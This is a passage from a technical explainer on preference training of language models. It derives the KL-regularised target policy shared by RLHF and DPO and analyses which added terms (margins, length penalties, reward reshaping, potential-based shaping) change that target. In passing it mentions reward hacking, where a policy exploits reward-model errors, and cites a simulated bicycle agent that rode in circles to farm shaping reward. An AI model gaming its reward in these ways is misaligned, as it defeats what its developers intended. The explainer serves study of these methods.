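# Which terms can be added to a preference-training objective without changing the policy it aims at

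## The objectives of preference training and the policy they aim at

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the responses people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually also supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of the three optimisation methods of "post-training", alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

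The two standard methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to score well. DPO, which dates from 2023, skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In theory, both aim at the same policy. In practice, developers often add terms to the objective, such as a reward for each step of an answer, a margin, a penalty on length or an incentive to explore. Some of these terms change the policy that training aims at and others don't, and telling them apart requires an exact description of that policy. For the basic objective, this description can be written in one line.

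### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person (or another model standing in for one) preferred. The preferred response is usually written y_w and the rejected one y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

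To turn comparisons into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

    P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigma( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) ),    sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here sigma is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.731, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.881. This preference model is a strong assumption. For instance, it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to every response's reward leaves the differences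 unchanged.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average over the data of

    −log sigma( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

This loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, and large when it has the order wrong.

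### The KL-regularised objective and its one optimum

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the language model to earn as much of it as possible. The best policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. (A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, pi(y|x).) Developers avoid this because the reward model is only an estimate, and a poor one for text unlike the text it learned from. So they keep the policy near a fixed starting model, the reference policy pi_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the policy of log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ). For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

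    J(pi) = sum over y of pi(y|x) [ r(x,y) − beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) ]

and training maximises its average over prompts. The number beta, always positive, sets the weight of the drift penalty, so a small beta lets reward differences change the policy more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives three purposes for the penalty: it discourages reward hacking (high scores from responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes), it preserves variety in the responses, and it makes the optimisation problem well posed.

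The last of these matters most here, because the objective has exactly one maximum and one can write it down. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

    pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/beta ) / Z(x)

    Z(x) = sum over y of pi_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/beta )

Z(x) is the normalising constant, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the prompt and covers all responses at once. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

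    r(x,y) = beta log( pi*(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x)

Put this expression into J in place of r. The reference policy drops out, and what remains is

    J(pi) = beta log Z(x) − beta KL( pi || pi* )

The first term does not involve pi, so training cannot change it. The second is a KL divergence, which by Gibbs' inequality is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore maximized only at pi = pi*. Any other policy scores lower by beta times its KL divergence from pi*.

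This optimum is the target policy, and it depends only on the objective. The derivation assumes that training can produce any probability distribution over responses, an assumption that Rafailov and colleagues' version makes explicit. A network with a finite number of parameters may be unable to represent the target exactly, and even if it can, gradient descent may not find it.

Its shape is easy to read if one compares two responses, because Z(x) then disappears:

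    pi*(y1|x) / pi*(y2|x) = [ pi_ref(y1|x) / pi_ref(y2|x) ] exp( ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) ) / beta )

Under the target policy, the odds between any two responses are their odds under the reference policy times a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the target policy, whatever its reward.

### A three-response example

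Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.776, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fifth column. B becomes more likely than A because its reward is one unit higher, which multiplies its odds against A by e (about 2.718). A still keeps more than a third of the probability because the reference policy favoured it and the objective penalizes drift from that policy.

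The untrained reference policy has an average reward of 1.1 and no penalty, so its objective value is 1.1. The target policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205, so its objective value is about 1.329, which is log Z, as the formula requires. A policy that always answers B gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty of 1.204 lowers its objective value to 0.796, below the untrained policy's. Halving beta to 0.5 moves the target to about (0.182, 0.808, 0.010), much closer to always answering B.

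### How DPO reaches the same target without a reward model

To maximise J in RLHF, developers have the policy generate responses, score them with the reward model, and update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They use reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so they cannot simply differentiate through the generation step. They still need this procedure when they know the formula for the target policy, because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible responses of 500 tokens alone.

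Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum. They took the expression for the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, the one with beta log Z(x) at the end, and substituted it into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards:

    r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)
      = [ beta log( pi*(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x) ) + beta log Z(x) ]
      − [ beta log( pi*(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ) + beta log Z(x) ]

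Both responses answer the same prompt, so beta log Z(x) is the same number in both brackets, and it cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replace the unknown pi* with the policy under training, take the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

    −log sigma( beta log( pi(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x) ) − beta log( pi(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ) )

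The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ), in place of r(x,y). In the example, the target policy's implicit rewards are −0.329 for A, 0.671 for B and −1.329 for C. Each differs from the true reward by the same amount, log Z, so the differences between responses match those of the true rewards, with B 1 above A and A 1 above C.

The same example shows that training settles at the target policy. For each pair, the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of beta times sigma(implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one). The weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. If many people compare A with B and their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, 73.1% favour B. At the target policy, leaving out the factor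 beta, each label for B has weight 0.269 and each label for A has weight 0.731 in the opposite direction. Averaged over all the labels, both sides contribute 0.731 × 0.269, so they cancel and training stops. The average loss on that pair is then 0.582, down from 0.693 at the start, when the policy equalled the reference. It cannot go lower because the labels disagree.

If there are enough preference comparisons to link all the responses and the policy can take any form, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) disputes that these conditions are enough. DPO appealed to practitioners immediately, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant.

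### Three places to add a term, and the reasons for doing it

An added term is any term that the original objective did not contain. The drift penalty is not an added term, because the original objective already includes it, even though common RLHF code subtracts it from the reward before running PPO. A new term can be added in three places: in the reward, inside the logistic function of a preference loss, or to the loss itself.

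A term added to the reward changes the score a response earns. One reason to add a term is to give denser feedback. A standard reward model scores a response once, at the end, whereas a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so training gets some information about where an answer went wrong. Another reason is to control length. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a reward for correct mathematical answers minus a penalty that starts once a response passes a set length and grows linearly up to a maximum. The correctness reward comes from checking answers rather than from human preferences, but the penalty is added to the reward just as it would be in preference training.

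Inside the logistic function, the simplest addition is a margin m, a number subtracted from the reward difference:

    −log sigma( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − m )

Meta's developers used this form for the reward model of Llama 2, with m reflecting how strongly annotators preferred one response, as Lambert recounts. The margin is meant to capture information that a bare label leaves out. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same form to DPO, subtracting the margin from the difference in implicit rewards and then dividing the result by an estimated scale.

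A DPO implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the gap between the rewards of two responses of unequal length partly reflects their length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, therefore replaces the sum with the mean per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) does the same. Of its 647 preference pairs, 447 concern style, and without the change a model could get those right on length alone. Averaging is a division, but it can be written as an added term equal to the mean minus the sum. Unlike a fixed margin, that term changes as the policy changes.

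Terms beside the loss bring their own gradient, and stability is the usual reason for them. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. Lambert describes a common remedy, which is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, averaged over its tokens and multiplied by a weight alpha:

    DPO loss − alpha × log pi(y_w|x) / (length of y_w)

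*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also uses a supervised term of this type, called retention, to anchor the likelihood of the preferred response. OpenAI used an earlier, related term to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. The developers mixed next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning objective because preference training had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks.

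Exploration terms are also added to the loss. Standard RLHF ignores how uncertain its reward estimates are, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compensates for this by adding a term to the DPO loss. While new preference data is still being collected, the term pushes the policy away from a fixed comparison policy, so that it tries responses that the data barely covers. When the dataset is closed, the term has the opposite sign and pulls the policy back toward the comparison policy.

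## Different meanings of "unchanged", and the rule for whole responses

In the three-response example, adding 1 to the reward of C changes the rewards of A, B and C to 1, 2 and 1. B is still the best response, but the target policy moves from (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) to (0.330, 0.538, 0.132), which makes C about two and a half times as likely as before. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes neither the best response nor the target. Whether a term "preserves the optimum" can therefore depend on whether "optimum" means the best response or the target policy.

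### What can stay the same

Five different things can survive a change to the reward:

- The best responses, and with them the policies that would be optimal without the drift penalty.
- The ranking of all policies, either by average reward or by the full objective J with its penalty.
- The target policy.
- The expected gradient, meaning the direction and size of the average training step at every possible policy.
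- The trained model, meaning the parameters that a particular run ends with.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) applies the same distinction to reward learning in general. For instance, an optimal policy and a probabilistic one each determine the reward only up to a set of transformations, and the two sets differ.

If a developer adds a term b(x,y) to the reward and keeps beta fixed, the target policy pi*, the ranking of policies by J and the expected gradient either all stay the same or all change. This is because J(pi) equals a constant minus beta KL( pi || pi* ), so beta and pi* determine J up to that constant, and therefore determine its ranking of policies and its gradient. Conversely, if the gradient is the same at every policy, J with b and J without it differ only by a constant, so the same policy maximizes both.

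An unchanged target implies an unchanged ranking of policies by average reward, which implies unchanged best responses. The reverse implications do not hold. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking but changes the target. Adding 1 to the reward for C preserves the best response but changes the ranking. Before the change, a policy that answers B half the time and C half the time has the same average reward as one that always answers A. Afterward, the first averages 1.5 and the second 1.

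| Change to the example | Best response | Ranking by average reward | Target policy | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every reward | same | same | same | same |
| Double every reward and beta | same | same | same | doubles |
| Double every reward | same | same | (0.182, 0.808, 0.010) | changes |
| Add 1 to C | same | changes | (0.330, 0.538, 0.132) | changes |

Two training runs with the same expected gradient can produce different models, because each run estimates that gradient from samples and stops after a limited number of steps. Conversely, a bonus for a response that the policy never samples during training changes the target policy but not the trained model.

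### The prompt-only rule

When a reward is given to whole responses, adding b(x,y) to it leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged if and only if b is a prompt-only term, meaning that for each prompt, b takes the same value at every response to which pi_ref gives positive probability.

One half of the proof covers the case b(x,y) = f(x). Every policy's average reward on prompt x then rises by f(x), so J rises by the same amount for all policies, and the policy with the highest J stays the same.

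For the converse, compare two responses y1 and y2 that the reference policy can produce. From the formula for the target policy,

    new odds of y1 against y2 = old odds × exp( ( b(x,y1) − b(x,y2) ) / beta )

If the target is unchanged, the odds are equal, so the exponential is 1 and b(x,y1) = b(x,y2). This holds for every such pair, so b is constant across these responses. A response with zero probability under the reference policy has zero probability under both targets, so b can take any value there. This exception rarely matters in practice because language models normally give every token some probability.

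Subtracting a prompt's average reward satisfies the rule. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalised rewards this way to reduce their variance, and that other work subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt. A length penalty or a bonus for good formatting doesn't satisfy the rule unless every response happens to get the same amount.

An added term can change the target policy even if it averages zero under the reference policy. For example, adding −0.4 to A, nothing to B and 1 to C gives an average of 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1 = 0 under the reference policy, but moves the target to (0.248, 0.604, 0.148).

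The first half of the proof never used the KL divergence, so it works for any penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, rely on this for f-divergences, a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes the KL divergence in both directions. Their optimum has the form

    pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) h( ( r(x,y) − lambda(x) ) / beta )

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and lambda(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raise every reward by f(x) and lambda(x) rises by f(x) too, so nothing else changes. The converse is less general. It holds for the divergences they cover, because h then gives different values for different inputs. Under a plain chi-squared penalty, which they exclude, the optimum can give a poor response a probability of exactly zero, and lowering its reward further then has no effect.

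More terms can be added without changing the optimal policy when training gives a reward at each step. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes all the step rewards that share one KL-regularised optimum. The description includes an arbitrary function of the partial response, which reduces to a constant for each prompt when the whole response counts as one step.

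### Reward classes in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues built the theory of DPO on reward differences that depend only on the prompt. They call two rewards equivalent if r(x,y) − r'(x,y) = f(x) for some function f, which divides all possible rewards into classes. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model (Lemma 1), since f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. They also prove that equivalent rewards have the same KL-regularised optimum (Lemma 2).

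Together they mean that the per-prompt constant, which comparisons cannot determine, has no effect on the target policy.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, every class contains the implicit reward of some policy. Subtracting beta log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the class gives this implicit reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same relation as a "constant shifted reward", with one constant C(x) for each prompt.

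Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies pi and pi' had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then

    pi'(y|x) = pi(y|x) exp( f(x) / beta )

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp( f(x)/beta ), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are the same. In the example, adding 5 to every reward also raises log Z by 5, from 1.329 to 6.329, so subtracting log Z leaves the implicit rewards unchanged.

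DPO therefore loses no generality when it replaces the reward model with a policy. It picks the one reward in each class for which Z(x) = 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right class.

### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a is a different matter from adding a constant, because

    exp( a r(x,y) / beta ) = exp( r(x,y) / (beta/a) )

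The new target is the original reward's target with beta divided by a. The target depends only on the ratio of reward to beta, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that scaling both by the same factor preserves the optimum.

Multiplying the reward by a factor that depends only on the prompt changes the target policy, whereas adding a term that depends only on the prompt does not. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this effect in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They study pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They show that the optimum of a KL-regularised pass@k objective is the ordinary optimum with each prompt's reward multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For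 k = 4, the multiplier is 2.916 when p* is 0.1 and 0.004 when p* is 0.9, so the reward has a strong effect on difficult prompts and almost none on easy ones during training.

DPO experiments give some idea of how much scale matters in practice. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with beta between 0.1 and 0.005. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.005 has the same effect on the target as multiplying the reward by 20. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The model based on Mistral 7B scored 14.03 at beta = 0.1, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005.

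Liu and colleagues also measured how often the Mistral model ranked held-out pairs correctly. When beta was lowered from 0.1 to 0.005, the accuracy of the model's implicit reward rose only from 0.718 to 0.766. The share of pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one rose from 0.495 to 0.704. The policy had changed a lot even though the reward's ordering of responses had changed little.

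### Reshaping the reward

Applying any strictly increasing function to the reward keeps the responses in the same order, so the best response stays the best. But unless the function only adds a constant, it changes the differences between rewards, and therefore the policy the objective aims at.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward r with sigma(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response that the reference policy gave to the same prompt. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response. When there are several reference responses, PAR averages the resulting rewards.

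If r_ref is fixed for each prompt, subtracting it doesn't change the target, but then applying the logistic function does. Suppose C, with a score of 0, is the reference response. The rewards 1, 2 and 0 become 0.731, 0.881 and 0.5, and with beta still at 1 the target becomes (0.496, 0.346, 0.158). B still has the highest reward, but A is now the most likely response. No choice of beta restores the old target, because the gap between B and A has shrunk by a factor of 6.7 and the gap between A and C by a factor of 4.3. If A is the reference response instead, the target is (0.482, 0.365, 0.153), so even a shift that depends only on the prompt can affect the target when a nonlinear function is applied after it.

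*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum for an order-preserving reward earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy, provided that the true rewards are not all equal and the reference policy can produce every response. In the example with C as the reference response, PAR's target earns an average of 1.188 on the original reward, compared with 1.1 for the reference policy and 1.534 for the original target.

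Fu and colleagues have a good reason to accept a different target, because they distrust the reward model's highest scores. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one epoch and had another model compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with PAR.

Fu and colleagues also tested two methods that only shift and rescale the reward. Dividing by the running standard deviation gave a win rate of 0.03%, and dividing by the running range (maximum minus minimum) gave 67.0%. At any moment in training, each method has the same target as the raw reward with a different beta. The range of a set of numbers is at least twice their standard deviation, so dividing by the range corresponds to a larger beta than dividing by the standard deviation. This fits another of their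 results, in which raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to steadier training of the critic, the network that predicts future reward in PPO, and they saw a smaller benefit with an algorithm that has no critic.

Clipping, which they also tried, lowers every reward above a ceiling to that ceiling. All responses with rewards above the ceiling then tie, so clipping can fail to preserve even which response is best.

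Changing the penalty can also amount to reshaping the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum when KL( pi_ref || pi ) replaces the usual KL( pi || pi_ref ). The new optimum is the one the usual penalty would give after a strictly increasing, convex transformation of the reward. In the example, this optimum is (0.331, 0.589, 0.080), so B's probability barely changes and C's rises by about half.

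Small values of beta reduce some of these differences. With a finite number of responses and a single best one, every strictly increasing reshaping leads to nearly the same target as beta approaches zero, because nearly all the probability goes to the best response. For continuous rewards, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar result for the transformations it considers, with the KL divergence between the optimal policies shrinking in proportion to beta. This result cannot hold for every increasing function. For example, if rewards under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we double them, the KL divergence of the old target from the new one approaches 1 − log 2, about 0.307, as beta approaches zero.

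### How far a term can move the target

A term that breaks the prompt-only rule may still do little harm. Suppose that, for some prompt, the largest and smallest values of b differ by at most D. The new target is the old one reweighted:

    pi_new(y|x) = pi*(y|x) exp( b(x,y)/beta ) / W(x)

    W(x) = sum over y of pi*(y|x) exp( b(x,y)/beta )

Each response's log-probability changes by b(x,y)/beta − log W(x). Since W(x) is an average of exp(b(x,y)/beta) over responses, log W(x) lies between the smallest and largest values of b(x,y)/beta. So no log-probability can change by more than D/beta, and no probability by more than a factor of exp(D/beta).

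For the divergence between the two targets, average the change over the old target and reverse the sign:

    KL( pi* || pi_new ) = log W(x) − (average of b(x,y)/beta under pi*)

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, limits the right-hand side to one eighth of the square of their range. Here the range is at most D/beta, so

    KL( pi* || pi_new ) ≤ D² / (8 beta²)

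Rogers and Steinke (2021) use the same argument in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*. The exponential mechanism is a method for choosing an option at random while protecting the privacy of the people in a dataset. It gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, so its distributions have the same form as the target policy.

Adding 1 to C gives D/beta = 1 and a bound of 0.125. The actual divergence is 0.034. The log-probability of C rises by 0.913, and those of A and B each fall by 0.087.

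The same bound on the divergence holds with the two targets swapped. The new target's shortfall in the original J is beta times this swapped divergence, so it is at most D²/(8 beta). In the example, J falls by 0.045, from 1.329 to 1.284. Wu and colleagues prove a related bound for their wider family of penalties, in which the loss is at most a constant times an average of the squared difference between the two rewards.

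The squared bound is accurate when D/beta is small and too pessimistic when it is large. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out the exact worst case. Writing e for D/beta, it is

    e / (exp(e) − 1) + log( (exp(e) − 1) / e ) − 1

| D/beta | Limit on the change in any probability | Squared bound on the KL divergence | Exact worst case |
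|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | factor of 1.11 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | factor of 2.72 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 5 | factor of 148 | 3.125 | 2.418 |
| 10 | factor of 22,026 | 12.5 | 6.698 |

Whether a bonus is small or large therefore depends on its size relative to beta. Fu and colleagues set their KL coefficient to 0.005 in the Gemma2-2B comparison. At that setting, a bonus that varied by 0.01 between responses would give D/beta = 2, enough to make some responses up to 7.4 times as likely under the target policy.

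## Potential-based shaping for rewards given token by token

The prompt-only rule applies to a reward for a whole response. Process rewards, step bonuses and a critic's running estimates are given before the response is complete, and they can differ from token to token even when their total is the same for every response. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a form of step reward that can be added to any sequential task without changing the optimal policy, and papers on language models often cite its theorem. For text, whether a reward of this form preserves the optimal policy depends on how it is defined at the end of the response.

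### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a sequential task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor gamma. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by gamma^t, so later rewards count less when gamma is below 1.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out the version for language models in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic. A special token ends the response. They note that RLHF typically uses no discount (gamma = 1).

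Write s_0 for the prompt x, s_t for the prompt with the first t tokens of the response, and a_t for the token that turns s_t into s_(t+1). A response of T tokens ends in the state s_T, which is the pair (x,y). Its reward is the sum of its step rewards:

    r(x,y) = r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + ... + r(s_(T−1),a_(T−1))

A standard reward model gives zero reward at every token except the last, where it gives r(x,y). The drift penalty is also a sum over tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The objective J therefore has the same value and the same target policy whether a response counts as a single action or as T actions, one per token.

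### The theorem, its proof and its converse

Reward shaping means giving a learner extra rewards during a task so that it learns faster. A badly chosen extra reward can lead the learner to pursue that reward instead of the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

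Ng and his co-authors' remedy is to charge for moving away as much as one pays for approaching. Choose a potential function Phi, which assigns a number to every state, and pay the discounted change in it at each step:

    F(s,s') = gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with F added to the reward if and only if it is optimal without F. To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along any path, discounting each one:

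    [ gamma Phi(s_1) − Phi(s_0) ] + gamma [ gamma Phi(s_2) − Phi(s_1) ] + gamma² [ gamma Phi(s_3) − Phi(s_2) ] + ...

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the total is

    gamma^T Phi(s_T) − Phi(s_0)

In a process that never ends, with gamma below 1 and Phi bounded, the remaining term shrinks to zero and the total is −Phi(s_0). Actions don't affect Phi(s_0), so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The same holds from any later state s, where the total is −Phi(s). Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

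If the optimum doesn't change, the benefit has to come from faster learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the return that an optimal policy would earn from each state onward. With that potential, the optimal value in the shaped problem is zero everywhere, and the learner can choose well by looking one step ahead. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the potential serves as an initial guess in a simple case, Q-learning with a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as a learner without them whose estimates for each state s start Phi(s) higher. The two behave identically if they choose actions only by the differences between their estimates.

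Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential form, it leads the learner to a suboptimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) restates this in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* as the claim that no other form is safe for all transition dynamics. Another form can still be harmless in a particular environment with a particular reward. For instance, adding 1 to the reward of C in the three-response example leaves B as the best response. Language models work in one environment with one transition rule, so a theorem about all environments cannot determine which terms harm them.

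### What happens when an episode ends

The proof assumed a process that never ends, but responses do end, which leaves the term gamma^T Phi(s_T) in the return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can reverse a decision. In its example, the starting state has potential 0. One action leads to a terminal state with reward 0 and potential 1000, and another leads to a terminal state with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first action has a return of 1000 gamma and the second has a return of 100 + 10 gamma, so the worse action has the higher return whenever gamma exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

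His solution is to set the potential to zero at the state that ends the episode, even if a time limit ends it. The shaping reward at the last step is then −Phi(s_(T−1)), which cancels the potential the policy has built up. For a language model, a response that stops at the maximum length counts as finished, so its potential must be zero, even though the same text would keep its ordinary potential in a run with a higher limit.

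Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the final step, but found that it only moves the problem back one step. The shaping rewards then total gamma^(T−1) Phi(s_(T−1)) − Phi(s_0), and the second-to-last state depends on the policy's choices as much as the last one does.

The original theorem needs no separate condition on the final potential because of how it treats the end of an episode. With a discount, the process can be treated as staying in its final state forever and receiving a shaping reward of (gamma − 1) Phi(s_T) at each further step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −gamma^T Phi(s_T), which cancels the term left over from the earlier steps. Training code stops at the end of the response, so it omits these rewards. Without a discount, the theorem assumes that every episode ends in the same absorbing state, so the final potential is the same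 for all paths. Text could be described this way by sending all finished responses to a common end state, and the potential form would then include the condition. The usual description instead makes each finished response its own terminal state, with its own potential.

The terminal condition for text is therefore that Phi takes the same value at every finished response to a prompt. This value is usually zero. Any constant works without a discount, but with a discount the constant must be zero, because gamma^T times a non-zero constant depends on the length of the response.

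### The version for the KL-regularised objective

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns policies that maximise reward alone. The step to the KL-regularised objective is short because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy, and shaping changes neither. With gamma = 1, the shaped objective for one prompt is

    J_shaped(pi) = J(pi) + (average of Phi(x,y) under pi) − Phi(x)

Under the terminal condition the average is a constant, so the same policy still maximises J, as it does when we add any term that depends only on the prompt. The same proof covers entropy-regularised objectives, which reward a policy for being random. The KL-regularised objective is one of these, with beta log pi_ref(a|s) added to each step reward.

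The converse is much tighter here than in Ng and colleagues' setting. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe every reward for which a given policy is the entropy-regularised optimum in a fixed discounted environment. Translated to the KL-regularised objective with deterministic transitions, these are the rewards

    r(s,a) = beta log( pi*(a|s) / pi_ref(a|s) ) + gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s)

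with one reward for each choice of Phi. Two rewards with the same optimum therefore differ by potential-based shaping and nothing else. Kim and colleagues' description of step rewards has the same structure. For text that ends, Phi must also meet the terminal condition, because without it the formula covers every reward there is.

### Why the potential form is empty for text

Take any added step reward b(s,a) at all. Set the potential of the prompt to zero and let the potential of each partial response be the total that b has paid so far:

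    Phi(s_t) = b(s_0,a_0) + b(s_1,a_1) + ... + b(s_(t−1),a_(t−1))

Let Phi(s_t) be the sum of the step rewards b before step t. Then Phi(s_(t+1)) − Phi(s_t) = b(s_t,a_t), so every step reward is a change in some potential. With a discount gamma, Phi also starts at zero, and we set Phi(s_(t+1)) = (Phi(s_t) + b(s_t,a_t)) / gamma.

This works because a state in text generation is a complete history. Only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the shaping rewards given along the way have only one possible total. In most environments, many histories can lead to the same state. A robot can reach the same square of a grid by two routes, and a shaping reward has the potential form only if its total is the same on both. This requirement rules out the bicycle's circles, since the rewards around a loop must add up to zero. Text generation has no loops, because each token makes the text longer.

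A term can have the potential-based form and still change the optimal policy. Suppose a developer adds a reward of 3 for each line of reasoning, which encourages the policy to write more lines. This bonus is a potential difference, with Phi equal to three times the number of lines so far. The original reward also has this form, with Phi equal to zero at every unfinished response and to r(x,y) at every finished one. If the form were enough to preserve the optimum, adding the original reward to a reward of zero would change nothing, and training on human preferences would have the same target as training on no reward.

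What separates harmless terms from the rest is the total. With gamma = 1, the shaping rewards for a response add up to

    Phi(x,y) − Phi(x)

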